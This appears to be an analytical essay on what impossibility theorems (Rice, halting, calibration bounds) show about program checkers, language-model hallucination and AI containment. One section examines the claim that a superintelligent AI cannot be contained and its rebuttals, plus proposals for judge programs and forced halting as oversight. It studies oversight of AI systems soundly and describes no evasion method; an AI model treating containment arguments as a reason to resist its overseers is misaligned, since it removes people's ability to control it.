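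A checker that may reply "unknown" never has to give a wrong answer. *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, by Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, describes such a tool, which tries to prove that a program finishes and can handle more than 20,000 lines of code. They tested it on device drivers, the programs an operating system uses to control hardware such as printers.

Termination proofs use Turing's idea of finding a quantity that falls at every step and can't fall forever. For example, suppose a loop runs as long as two whole numbers x and y are both above zero. In each round the user either lowers x by 1 and raises y by 1, or just lowers y by 1. Either choice lowers 2x + y by exactly 1. If x starts at 3 and y at 2, then 2x + y starts at 8, so the loop can't last more than eight rounds, whatever the user chooses. Such a quantity can be hard to find but is usually easy to check.

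In *Proving Program Termination* (2011), Cook and his colleagues point out that a tool could meet their modified goal by always replying "unknown", just as a chatbot could avoid falsehoods by never answering. The difficulty is keeping that reply rare. They report that newer tools keep it rare enough to be useful on moderately sized industrial programs, including Windows device drivers.

Other tools always give a verdict but sometimes raise a false alarm. Suppose a tool tracks only the range of each number and has worked out that x is between −5 and 5. It warns that 1/x may divide by zero, even if x is never 0. Because the range includes every value x can take, the tool never misses a real division by zero. Astrée, which Patrick Cousot and his colleagues built in Paris, works this way. In 2003 it proved that the Airbus A340's flight-control software, 132,000 lines of C, contains no run-time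 errors such as division by zero.

A third approach is to restrict the language. Linux lets users add small programs, called eBPF programs, to the core of the operating system. Until 2019 it rejected any that contained a loop. A program without loops must stop, so Linux could confirm that a program would halt by checking its text for loops. It also checked that the program used only the memory it was allowed to. Rice's proof doesn't work here because T contains P, and if P has a loop then T isn't a legal program. The restriction also excluded many harmless loops, and later versions accept loops that Linux can show will end.

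Engineers can also write a proof for one particular program. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and his colleagues in Australia did this for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of C. They proved that the code does only what its specification allows, assuming that the compiler and the hardware work correctly. People spent several years finding the proof, and a computer checked each step. Pérez-Acle compares such evidence to a receipt, which is quick to check but may take forever to find.

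### Containing a superintelligent program

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reasoning to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person. It defines a machine as containable if some strategy stops the machine from acting whenever its program R would harm people on input D, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy has to determine correctly whether R causes harm on D.

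Their proof uses a two-line program called HaltHarm. It takes a program and an input, runs the program on that input, and then carries out an instruction that harms people. HaltHarm does harm exactly when the program it runs halts. A method that could determine whether any given program does harm on any given input would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

This proof assumes nothing about intelligence, and it applies equally to a spreadsheet that runs macros. Alfonseca and colleagues write that nobody can prove in general that launching a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, yet we use our phones every day. They also quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with pencil and paper is in effect a universal machine, meaning one that can carry out any program. Their proof therefore implies that no method can predict, for every set of instructions, whether a clerk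 who follows them will do harm. In an interview with Yuan (2021), Alfonseca asked whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, traces the core of that paper's argument to Rice's theorem and objects that engineers are interested in particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Likewise, anyone can predict the behaviour of a program that only prints "I am not dangerous".

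Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this. They assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, and that its language includes a harmful instruction. They also argue that restricted languages wouldn't help, because the problems we would want such a machine to solve, like epidemics and climate change, are too broad. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and that even a very capable system doesn't need to.

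CSER's conclusion seems right to me, but "particular programs" needs some care. HaltHarm is a particular program, and no method can judge it correctly on every input. A supervisor doesn't need to judge every input, though, because she can see from the program's two lines that it can do harm on some of them and refuse to run it at all. This doesn't count as containment under the definition, because she also loses the harmless runs.

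The assumption is also too weak to support the conclusion. A program can simulate every other program and still be harmless if it only prints the results and ignores any harmful instruction. In the proof, harm is a single labelled instruction, so a supervisor could block it when it came up, without predicting anything. Real harm has no such label, which is a much better reason than the halting problem to worry about containing a powerful AI.

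The paper became more careful over time. The preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), argues that containment is in principle impossible. The 2021 abstract narrows this to "total containment", and the text adds that undecidability doesn't make every program unpredictable. It also says that approximate methods exist, but that their error rate can at best be small, not zero. Even this is too pessimistic, because a tool that may answer "unknown" can avoid wrong verdicts entirely. The title of the Max Planck Society's public announcement, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes well beyond what the theorem establishes.

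### Systems built to stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) draw a more constructive conclusion from Rice's theorem. They assume a judge, a program that reads an AI system's input and output and approves or rejects the output. No method can decide for every AI system whether the judge would approve all its outputs. So they recommend building systems from parts with proven properties and ensuring that the systems always stop.

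An ordinary neural network applies a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple functions, so it always finishes. If its input has L bits, one could in principle try all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs and show each output to the judge, so the question is decidable. But 1,000 bits allow about 10<sup>301</sup> inputs, far too many to test. Melo and colleagues prefer to run the judge on each output as it appears and substitute a stock reply if the judge rejects it.

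An agent that calls the network repeatedly can lose the guarantee, because the loop may never end. Their remedy is a counter that forces a stop after a set number of steps.

They write that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable too, but this also requires a limit on the inputs. For example, a program could take a number n, run P for n steps, and output "bad" if P has stopped by then and "good" otherwise. This program always halts, but deciding whether it ever outputs "bad" is equivalent to deciding whether P halts.

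Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their paper rephrases established theorems, and that halting makes alignment decidable without making any system aligned. The decidability result depends mostly on having a judge. If we had a program that could reliably judge whether any answer is true, we could stop hallucinations by using it to filter the answers of any chatbot that always halts.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that halting gives a guarantee only for one fixed system. A system that rewrites itself might become any of infinitely many finite systems, and the guarantee would have to cover them all. He relies on a 1950 theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no program can list all and only the logical statements that hold in every finite structure.

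He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety. Taken literally, that is too strong. A program that rewrites itself every day to print the next whole number never stops changing, yet it clearly will never open a safe. His proof shows that no algorithm can settle the matter for every self-modifying system, so the impossibility again depends on requiring one algorithm to handle every case.

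### All programs and this program

Cook and colleagues attribute much of the pessimism about termination to a misplaced word. Turing proved that we are "unable to always prove termination", but many people took him to have shown that we are "always unable" to do so. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) makes a similar mistake when it infers that machines are inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before running them. But loop-free programs always stop, so Linux could correctly predict that they would before running them.

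A single yes/no question about a single program is always decidable, because either the checker that always outputs "yes" or the one that always outputs "no" is correct. We don't know which one is correct for the Goldbach program, but no theorem guarantees that we never will.

The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues use to show how hard containment would be, has progressed in this way. The problem is to find how long a machine with n internal states, started on a blank tape, can run before it stops. No program can solve it for every n. In 2021 the answer for five states was unknown, and the longest-running five-state machine known to stop did so after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge produced a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine that stops runs longer.

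Likewise, a proof that every model fails on some ground truth doesn't show that a particular model fails on our questions. Rice's proof constructs programs on which a claimed checker fails, much as Theorem 3 of Xu and colleagues constructs a ground truth on which a model fails. We can learn nothing from either proof about the programs on our computer or the questions we put to a chatbot unless they resemble the ones in the proof.

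Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs built to defeat a checker, and found the obstruction to be "adversarial rather than typical". This is only suggestive, because the programs people write aren't random. He also proves that for any checkable rulebook of n bits that never approves an unsafe program, there is a safe program of about n bits that it fails to approve. For a large checker, the guaranteed failure may therefore be a program as long as the checker.

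The comparison with verification makes language models look easier to verify than they are. Klein and his colleagues had an exact specification of what seL4 should do, but nobody has one for the questions people ask a chatbot. We therefore can't prove that a chatbot answers them correctly, and have to measure its errors on a sample. Even with a specification, a proof may take too long. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2017 result that verifying simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast on every case. The paper grants that narrow alignment problems may be solvable, but still uses the 2021 containment theorem as a limit on monitoring AI systems.

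### Which error to accept

Rice's theorem applies to every program checker, yet it was useful to the people who build them because it saved them from looking for a perfect one. The reasoning behind the triviality objection implies that it should have been useless to them. Anyone who designs a checker for all programs has to decide whether it will miss some faults, raise some false alarms or sometimes give no verdict. *Termination Analysis without the Tears* sorts termination tools along these lines, into those with strong guarantees that work only in limited circumstances and those that work widely but have weak guarantees.

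Pérez-Acle shows that the available choices also depend on the rule. If the rule is never to open the safe, a checker can eventually catch every violation by running each program and watching it, but no checker can eventually clear every program that obeys the rule. If the rule is that every customer must eventually get an answer, no checker can do either, because a customer who has waited a year might still get an answer tomorrow, and answering one customer doesn't guarantee that the next will get an answer.

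Which error to accept then depends on its consequences. For flight-control software, engineers would rather look into a hundred false alarms than miss one division by zero. A programmer hunting for bugs in a video game may prefer a tool that misses some bugs, because she will stop reading its warnings if most are false.

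## Compare results that not every system falls under

Rice's theorem covers every program checker, and Theorem 3 of Xu and colleagues covers every computable system. Other theorems about hallucination have assumptions that a plain lookup table or a careful person doesn't meet, so claim (a), that the proof holds of every computable system, needs to be checked separately for each theorem.

### Facts that appear once

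Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, ask how often a model produces false statements, not whether it ever does. They focus on arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. An example is who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. Arithmetic isn't arbitrary in this sense, because a learner can pick up its rules from examples.

The setting is easy for the model. The training data are n documents, each with at most one fact, drawn independently from a source that contains no falsehoods. The model then writes its own documents without a prompt, and its hallucination rate is the share of them that contain a falsehood.

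The theorem is about calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days when she gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. For text, we group all the statements that a model produces with the same probability. The model is calibrated if, in every group, the source produces the statements with that same probability on average. Different wordings of one fact count as one statement.

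Suppose a source is equally likely to mention the birthday of any of 1,000 people, and the training data contain 1,600 of these mentions. On average, about 200 people are never mentioned and about 320 are mentioned exactly once. Those 320 mentions are 20 per cent of the 1,600. The 200 people who were never mentioned will also account for about 20 per cent of the birthdays the source mentions next.

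The two percentages agree for a reason that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Turing's. If we remove a random mention from the training data, the chance that its fact doesn't appear in the rest is the share of mentions whose fact appears only once. The chance is nearly the same for the next mention from the source, so its fact is new about 20 per cent of the time.

At least about 20 per cent of a calibrated model's output is therefore birthdays that were not in its training data. The model has no information about these dates, so only one guess in 365 is right. Its hallucination rate is about 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9 per cent.

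The general result of Kalai and Vempala holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Miscalibration is at most one, and it is zero for a calibrated model. The result also assumes that, after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

The third term is large for birthdays because there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one. It equals 300/364, or 0.82, so the formula guarantees nothing when only 20 per cent of birthdays appear once. If we accept 90 per cent confidence, the term falls to 0.08. The formula works better for facts like the tuna sandwich, where false combinations outnumber true ones by much more.

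The theorem gives no reason to expect errors on facts that usually appear several times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala put references to books and articles in this group, because authors advertise their work, and suggest that invented references may come from limited model capacity. Court decisions that later cases cite probably belong there too, so the theorem doesn't explain the invented cases in the New York brief. Guo and Li's argument about memory is a more plausible explanation.

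### From judging statements to producing them

Kalai and colleagues obtain a more general bound by comparing two tasks, producing valid statements and recognizing them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Their inequality is

err ≥ 2 × err<sub>iiv</sub> − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model produces an error, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is its error rate on an "Is it valid?" test. Half of the test items are valid statements drawn from the source, and half are errors drawn at random from E. We count the model as judging a statement valid if it produces that statement with a probability above 1/|E|. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives statements above this threshold and the total that the source gives them.

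The proof treats the two kinds of test mistake separately:

1. Suppose an error is above the threshold, so the model wrongly passes it. It makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|. It therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err<sub>iiv</sub>.
2. Suppose a valid statement is below the threshold, so the model wrongly rejects it. Up to a difference of δ, the model gives the statements below the threshold as much total probability as the source does. The valid ones can take up at most |V|/|E| of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must fall on errors.

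In the birthday example, V contains 1,000 statements and E contains 364,000. The calibrated model spreads 20 per cent of its output evenly over 365 dates for each of 200 people, so each guess has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold. When used to classify statements, it rejects those people's 200 true birthdays, which make up 10 per cent of the test, and gets everything else right. The bound is 20 per cent minus 0.3, or 19.7 per cent, and the model's actual error rate is 19.9 per cent.

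This inequality assumes error-free training text and a model that assigns a probability to every statement. It doesn't involve computability or infinitely many questions. Kalai and colleagues write that their analysis does not rely on transformers or next-word prediction, and that bad training data would probably raise the error rate further.

They also prove a version for models that receive questions and may reply "I don't know". Let sr be the share of the N training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. If every question has at least 364 wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99 per cent

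err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With sr at 20 per cent and 100 million examples, a model with δ = 0 errs at least 18.0 per cent of the time. With one million examples, the guaranteed minimum is 7.7 per cent. Expecting 20 per cent errors when 20 per cent of birthdays appear once is therefore a good rule of thumb for very large data sets, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it for small ones.

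Unlike the diagonal theorems, the bound also differs between models, because a poor model makes more mistakes as a judge. A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", it uses only "out of". If the choices are "her mind" and "his mind" and the two prompts are equally common, it is wrong half the time whatever probabilities it assigns. Nearly any system that uses the whole sentence escapes this limit.

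### Which systems meet the assumptions

The inequality holds for anything that assigns probabilities to statements, so in one sense it passes the substitution test. But when δ is large, its right-hand side is zero or negative, so it doesn't imply that the system makes any errors. The result is therefore informative only for systems with a small δ.

A lookup table could store every birthday in the training data and reply "I don't know" for the 200 missing people. If the source always gives a date, the table differs from it on 20 per cent of questions, so δ is 20 per cent, which cancels the bound. If the table instead uses a random number generator to pick a date for each missing person, it becomes calibrated and is wrong about 20 per cent of the time. Kalai and colleagues use essentially this device to prove that nobody can improve their bound by much.

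A search engine that returns stored pages doesn't generate statements, so the theorem applies only if we treat the engine as a generator of random text. A program that picks words by their frequency does generate text, but mostly gibberish. It produces true birthdays far less often than the source does, so it is badly calibrated for facts. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about trigram models, which are calibrated word by word but rarely produce plausible falsehoods.

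A person who admits she doesn't know a stranger's birthday is in the same position as the table without the random numbers. But if a newspaper hired her to write 1,000 birthday notices that were statistically indistinguishable from the real ones, she would have to invent about 200 of them.

| System | δ in the birthday example | Errors the bound guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Well-trained base model | Near 0 | About 20 per cent |
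| Lookup table that guesses missing dates | 0 | About 20 per cent |
| Lookup table that replies "I don't know" | 20 per cent | None |
| Search engine that returns stored pages | Not defined | None |
| Program that picks words by frequency | Large | None |
| Person who admits ignorance | About 20 per cent | None |
| Person imitating the source's statistics | Near 0 | About 20 per cent |

So claim (a) is false if it means that every system must hallucinate at this rate. Whether a system falls under the theorem depends on what the system does, and a table or a person can fall under it or not.

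### Whether real models are calibrated

The main argument that base models are calibrated is that training rewards a model for giving high probability to real text. Suppose the source produces the statements above the threshold 80 per cent of the time but the model produces them only 70 per cent of the time. Raising the model's probabilities for all these statements by one factor, and lowering the others to match, would fit the text better. Kalai and colleagues prove that δ equals the size of the improvement per unit of such a change, so a model at a minimum of the training loss has δ = 0, provided it is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

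Kalai and Vempala show that a model can be close to the best possible loss and hardly ever produce a falsehood. If any model is changed to output the word "yay" 99 per cent of the time and its usual text otherwise, it hallucinates less than 1 per cent of the time. Its loss rises by at most log<sub>2</sub> 100, or about 6.6 bits per document, which is small for a long document. The argument for calibration depends on training removing even small losses like this one when they are easy to remove.

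Measurements support the assumption for base models, but only indirectly. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's stated probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred answers, and matched it less closely afterwards. Kalai and Vempala caution that calibration on a multiple-choice test isn't the kind in their theorem, and that their kind takes too much computation to measure for many models. The single-threshold δ is easier to measure, since a company can compare how often real and generated texts exceed the threshold.

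*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns, tests the trade-off in simulations where the researchers control the facts. Hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared once. When they gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 per cent of the data, miscalibration increased and hallucination fell by half in some cases. The bound would lead us to expect this, although a small simulation can't show how large the effect is in a commercial model.

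The calibration assumption is weakest for the chatbots that people use, which companies train further after the base stage. A summary of a talk by Santosh Vempala on the work of Kalai and colleagues even says that penalizing "I don't know" destroys calibration. When the calibration error δ is large, the bound is consistent with a chatbot that never errs, so it can't explain why chatbots still do. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked to state Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew it.

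Kalai and colleagues blame hallucination on the way tests are usually scored, under which even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". This explanation applies to students as well as chatbots.

The other assumptions are open to objection too. Real documents contain many facts, and facts overlap. For example, someone who had lunch at a restaurant last Tuesday has eaten there at least once. Kalai and Vempala accept that these differences might make the true minimum rate lower than their theorem suggests.

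### Giving up calibration without giving up new statements

Das and Srivastava show, within the same framework, that giving up calibration isn't enough to avoid hallucination. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. Every model that hallucinates innovates, because the training data are all true. A model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates, because nearly all unseen statements are false and nothing in the data shows which ones are true.

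Suppose there are a million possible statements, at most 1,000 of them are true, and the model was trained on 800 of the true ones. If 10 per cent of its output consists of unseen statements, then with 95 per cent confidence at least 9.8 per cent of its output is false. Concentrating that 10 per cent on a single unseen statement doesn't help, because that statement is almost certainly false. More training data doesn't help either, unless the model stops producing unseen statements.

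This result covers more systems than the calibration theorem. The word-frequency program innovates, as does a person who makes up birthdays, but a table that only repeats its entries doesn't. However, the proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which doesn't hold for anyone who can reason or check statements. A person can write a correct inequality between two numbers that nobody has compared. Das and Srivastava note that feedback on a model's outputs may reduce hallucination while the model continues to innovate.

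They also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked one human judge and four language models whether each new text was a review. The share of new texts closely tracked the share that the judges rejected. The judges weren't checking facts, so this is better evidence about whether a text makes sense than whether it is true.

### Generating a language from examples

Another line of work removes probabilities and finds that hallucination is often avoidable. An opponent picks a language, meaning an infinite set of strings, from a collection the generator knows. The opponent reveals its strings one at a time, and after each one the generator must output a string it hasn't been shown. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, everything it outputs belongs to the language.

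Suppose each language in the collection is the set of all multiples of some whole number. After seeing 12, 18 and 30, the generator can't determine whether the language is the multiples of 1, 2, 3 or 6, but it can safely output 36, which belongs to all four. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that a generator can succeed for any collection whose languages we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Limiting the output to safe choices may leave out much of the language, and later researchers have studied how much a generator can cover.

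In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) consider uncountable collections of languages. They allow the generator to make errors forever and measure the long-run share of its outputs that are wrong. For every rate above zero, they construct a collection that a generator can handle with that error rate but no lower one. For another collection, the opponent can prevent any given generator from ever producing a correct string. Some collections require infinitely many errors but allow their share of the outputs to shrink to zero, like the errors in Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues.

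These limits apply to any rule that maps a list of examples to a new string, even if no program can compute it. A person meets this definition if she always answers and gives the same answer to the same examples. A lookup table that repeats its examples doesn't meet it, nor does a search engine that returns them, because every output must be new. The word-frequency program meets it if its outputs are new and we fix its random choices in advance.

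The negative results have little practical reach. We can number all programs, so we can also number all the languages that some program can recognize. The positive theorem covers the collection of all these languages, although the generator it guarantees need not be a program. Any collection that forces a positive error rate must therefore include languages that no program recognizes.

### Systems whose parts compete

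Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks inside the model. He treats its components as bidders in an auction, each with partial knowledge, and lists four things we want from the way it combines them:

- It reports the components' knowledge truthfully.
- It doesn't create more confidence than they supplied.
- Every relevant component has a reason to take part.
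- The answer is the best that the available knowledge supports.

He proves that no method can do all four when the components compete over a fact they all hold. The proof uses the Green–Laffont theorem from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for people with private information. A committee therefore meets the assumptions more naturally than a transformer does. A lookup table with one entry per question doesn't meet them, because nothing in it competes. A single person meets them only if we describe her mind as competing parts.

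His third setting is closer to a transformer, which adds up scores from several internal channels and converts the total into probabilities. Suppose two channels would each give "yes" a probability of 73 per cent on their own. Adding their scores gives 88 per cent. That is correct if the channels have independent evidence and the odds were even to begin with, but too high if both scores reflect the same evidence. The mathematics is the same for a simple spam filter that adds up a score for each word.

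Karpowicz notes that his result doesn't show that every model or every question must fail, and that the size of the excess confidence depends on how we divide the model into channels. He also counts excess confidence as hallucination even when the answer is true, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a model will ever say something false. The theorem matches the design of a transformer more closely than the other results do, but its definition of hallucination is further from the usual one.

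### Specific to what?

None of these theorems applies only to language models. They differ in how many other systems they cover, and in what a designer must give up to build a system they don't cover.

| Result | What a system must do to fall under it | A system outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, Theorem 3 | Be computable, always finish and answer | A table that may leave blanks |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | Always produce a new string | A table that repeats its examples |
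| Das and Srivastava | Produce unseen statements about arbitrary facts | A table that repeats its examples |
| Kalai and Vempala | Match the statistics of its source | A table that replies "I don't know" |
| Karpowicz, auction setting | Combine parts that compete over a shared fact | A table with one entry per question |
| Trigram result | Choose each word from the previous two | A model that reads the whole sentence |

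The rows aren't steps on a single scale, because a committee can fall under Karpowicz's theorem without matching the statistics of anything. The number of systems a theorem covers is also a poor guide to what it explains. The trigram result is the most specific in the table but implies nothing about a current chatbot. The calibration theorem also covers a dictionary with a random number generator, yet it predicts that a base model will most often get wrong the kinds of fact that often appear only once in the training text, such as the birthdays of little-known people. This is because many other facts of the same kind then don't appear at all.

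## Decide what a limit on every system still shows about this one

A limit on every system is also a limit on each one. Conservation of energy applies to all machines, so a patent examiner can use it to reject a particular perpetual-motion machine without showing that it is worse than other machines. But she can't use the law to find out which of two engines burns less fuel, or why a particular car broke down.

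Impossibility theorems can be useful in the same way. Suppose a company announces a training method that, given enough examples, produces a model with no errors on any subject. Theorem 3 of Xu and colleagues shows that no such method exists for any computable model that must always answer, so an investor can reject the company's claim without testing anything. This use alone refutes claim (c), that the theorems have no bearing on language models.

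### Can a model check away its errors?

The company might reply that its model will check its own answers. Xu and colleagues rule this out as a complete cure in their Corollary 1, which states that no computable model can prevent itself from hallucinating. Suppose the model drafts an answer, looks for mistakes and rewrites the draft up to ten times. This procedure still takes a question and always finishes with an answer, so it is a total computable function, just as the model was without the checks. By Theorem 3, there is therefore some ground truth on which it hallucinates.

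That truth may differ from the one the unchecked model got wrong, and checking may remove every error on the original one. Xu and colleagues use the Fibonacci numbers to show how prompting can help. The sequence starts with 1 and 1, and each later number is the sum of the two before it. A program that finds the 30th by recomputing the earlier numbers whenever it needs them does 832,039 additions, while one that stores its results does 28. A model that switches to the shorter method may stop making mistakes on this task, and Corollary 1 doesn't rule that out.

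The corollary also depends on counting a refusal as an error. If only false statements count as errors, a model can avoid them all by giving only answers it can confirm, although it may then answer very little.

*The ceiling problem*, a Financial Express opinion column about the paper by Sikka and Sikka, claims more than this. It compares a model that checks its own work to a ruler that has to calibrate itself, and argues that a model can't recognize when a task is beyond it. But recognizing a limit can be much easier than overcoming it. A model asked for all 60-letter strings made from a and b can work out that there are about 1.15 billion billion and reply that the list is too long. Checking an answer can also be easier than finding it. No known method for finding which of 60 numbers add up to a given total is fast in every case, but anyone can check a proposed selection with at most 59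 additions. The column's more careful claim, that such aids raise the ceiling without removing it, does fit Corollary 1.

### What follows and what doesn't

The table lists conclusions people might draw about a particular chatbot from Theorem 3, assuming the theorem holds. A "no" means that the conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, though it may still be true for other reasons.

| Conclusion | Does it follow? | Reason |
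|---|---|---|
| No amount of training will make the chatbot right under every possible truth | Yes, if it must always answer | This is Theorem 3 applied to one system |
| It can't remove all its errors under every truth by checking itself | Yes, if it must always answer | The chatbot and its checks form one computable system |
| It must sometimes state a falsehood | No | It can decline to answer |
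| It will get some of its users' questions wrong | No | The correct answers to their questions may not be the ones in the proof |
| At least 1 per cent of its answers are wrong | No | Infinitely many errors can make up a tiny share of the answers people receive |
| It invented a court case because it is computable | No | A program that looks cases up is computable too, and doesn't invent them |
| It is less reliable than a person | No | The theorem doesn't compare error rates, and a person who must answer also fails under some truth |
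| It is no better than a rival chatbot | No | Both fall under the theorem even if one errs a hundred times as often |
| It is unsafe to use | No | That depends on how often it errs, what the errors cost and who checks them |
| Trying to reduce its errors is pointless | No | The theorem only rules out removing all of them under every truth |

Published work often treats such limits as causes of hallucination. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hallucination research, gives the example of a model that dates the start of Joe Biden's presidency to 2020 instead of January 2021. The survey first suggests that the training data contained too little about the date or that the model failed to recall it, which is plausible. But its chapter on causes also attributes factual errors to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem doesn't help explain the error, because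 it would apply equally to a model that gave the right date.

Li and colleagues also argue that models must contradict themselves because a formal system can't prove its own consistency. Gödel proved this only for consistent systems, which by definition contain no contradictions. An inconsistent system can prove its own consistency because it can prove everything. So even if a language model were a formal system of the right kind, the theorem wouldn't show that it contradicts itself.

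Futurism draws the conclusion about a product's usefulness in its headline, *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*. An agent is a model that carries out tasks without a person directing each step. In the paper, Sikka and Sikka claim only that models fail on tasks beyond a certain complexity, and much useful work may be simpler than that. Vishal Sikka says in the same article that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations".

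### Is the formal world part of the real one?

Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world. They assume that real models are total computable functions and that the formal world is part of the real world. The first assumption is a reasonable idealization, but the second needs more care. Kambhampati's complaint that the conclusion is too broad applies most strongly to the second.

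There are infinitely many formal worlds, each with its own correct output for every possible string. In one, the correct output for "What is the capital of France?" is "Paris". In another it is "Parit", the next five-letter string in alphabetical order, which the proof could use as the correct output if the model answered "Paris". If every real question had exactly one correct answer, only one of these worlds could match ours. Theorem 3 guarantees that a model fails in some formal world, but the proof doesn't show that the model fails in the one that matches ours.

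Real questions often have several correct answers, as Bowen Xu points out. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" can both correctly answer the same question. Many formal worlds with one acceptable answer per question then fit inside the real one, but a model that departs from such a world may have given a different acceptable answer. If each real question instead has only one correct answer, the formal world in the proof may not be part of the real one.

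Bowen Xu illustrates his objection with an adversarial world. A tester asks for 1 + 1, and when the model answers 2, the tester insists on 3. After training on that correction, the model answers 3, and the tester insists on 4. Later the tester marks "I don't know" wrong as well. The example shows how artificial the truth in the proof is, but it misrepresents the proof because Ziwei Xu and colleagues fix one truth that never changes. At each stage of training, their model fails on a question whose answer it hasn't yet seen.

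A narrower argument does apply to the real world. If a chatbot must answer "yes" or "no" to the question "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?", it will be wrong either way. "Yes" is wrong because its answer wasn't "no", and "no" is wrong because its answer was "no". The argument doesn't have to stipulate a strange truth, because the correct answer depends on what the chatbot actually replied. So no chatbot can correctly answer every yes/no question, and a person would fail in the same way.

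But this covers very few questions, and a chatbot that can use its own words can reply that neither answer would be true. Bowen Xu makes the same point about questions with no solution, where "Any answer is wrong for this question" is a good reply. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, by Suzuki and colleagues, similarly accepts the reply that the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms of set theory.

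Some of the time limits also carry over from the formal setting to real requests. Asking for all strings of 60 letters is a real request, and no current system could print the full list. Nobody chose its correct answer to defeat a model. Whether a limit carries over depends on whether something besides the proof makes the answer correct, as counting does for the strings but nothing does for "Parit".

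### What each side gets right

Xu and colleagues answered the definite question they asked, and they overreach mostly in applying the result to the real world. Their abstract includes an easily overlooked condition, that models will hallucinate "if used as general problem solvers". In an appendix defending language models, they argue that occasional mistakes are acceptable when speed and volume matter most, that people must verify the output when precision is critical, and that a wrong or strange output may even inspire an artist. They expect that developers can make hallucination less severe, and they list measuring its risk on real problems as an open question.

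Their definition is also more forgiving than the word "inevitable" suggests. A model hallucinates, in their sense, only if it has errors at every stage of training. Their example is truths whose answer is 0 for all but finitely many questions. A model that remembers its examples and otherwise answers 0 may get any number of answers wrong early in training, but once it has seen every exception it is always right. By their definition it doesn't hallucinate on any of these truths, despite its early errors.

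Suzuki and colleagues are right that errors on infinitely many questions can be too rare to matter, as their theorem about a memorizing program shows. They argue that engineers can ignore such errors, as they do in data compression. Suppose each digit of a long file is independently a 1 with probability 10 per cent and otherwise a 0. Claude Shannon proved that a program can compress such files to a little over 47 per cent of their length if it may fail on a set of unlikely files, and the chance of meeting one of these shrinks towards zero as the files get longer. However, a compression program can check whether a file is one of the unlikely ones and store it uncompressed, while someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject usually has no warning that the answer is wrong.

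Their conclusion that practical errors come from the data or the algorithm is also weaker than it sounds, because they count limits on computing time as problems with the algorithm. A failure to list all strings of 60 letters then counts as a problem with the algorithm, even though every algorithm would fail. So "not innate" means little more than "not due to the diagonal argument".

Bowen Xu agrees that hallucination is inevitable, but for a different reason. He treats it as a form of generalization, the step from examples to new cases. In what he calls an open world, the future may differ from the past and nobody can list all the tasks in advance. He uses Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and concludes that it always will be, until it is slaughtered.

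He separates two types of hallucination. Type I contradicts something in the training data. Developers can in principle correct it because the data are finite, though Guo and Li's result suggests that the model also needs enough memory. Type II is a wrong generalization to a new case, and no amount of past data can rule it out. He doesn't count outdated knowledge, such as the belief that the capital of China is still Chang'an, as hallucination.

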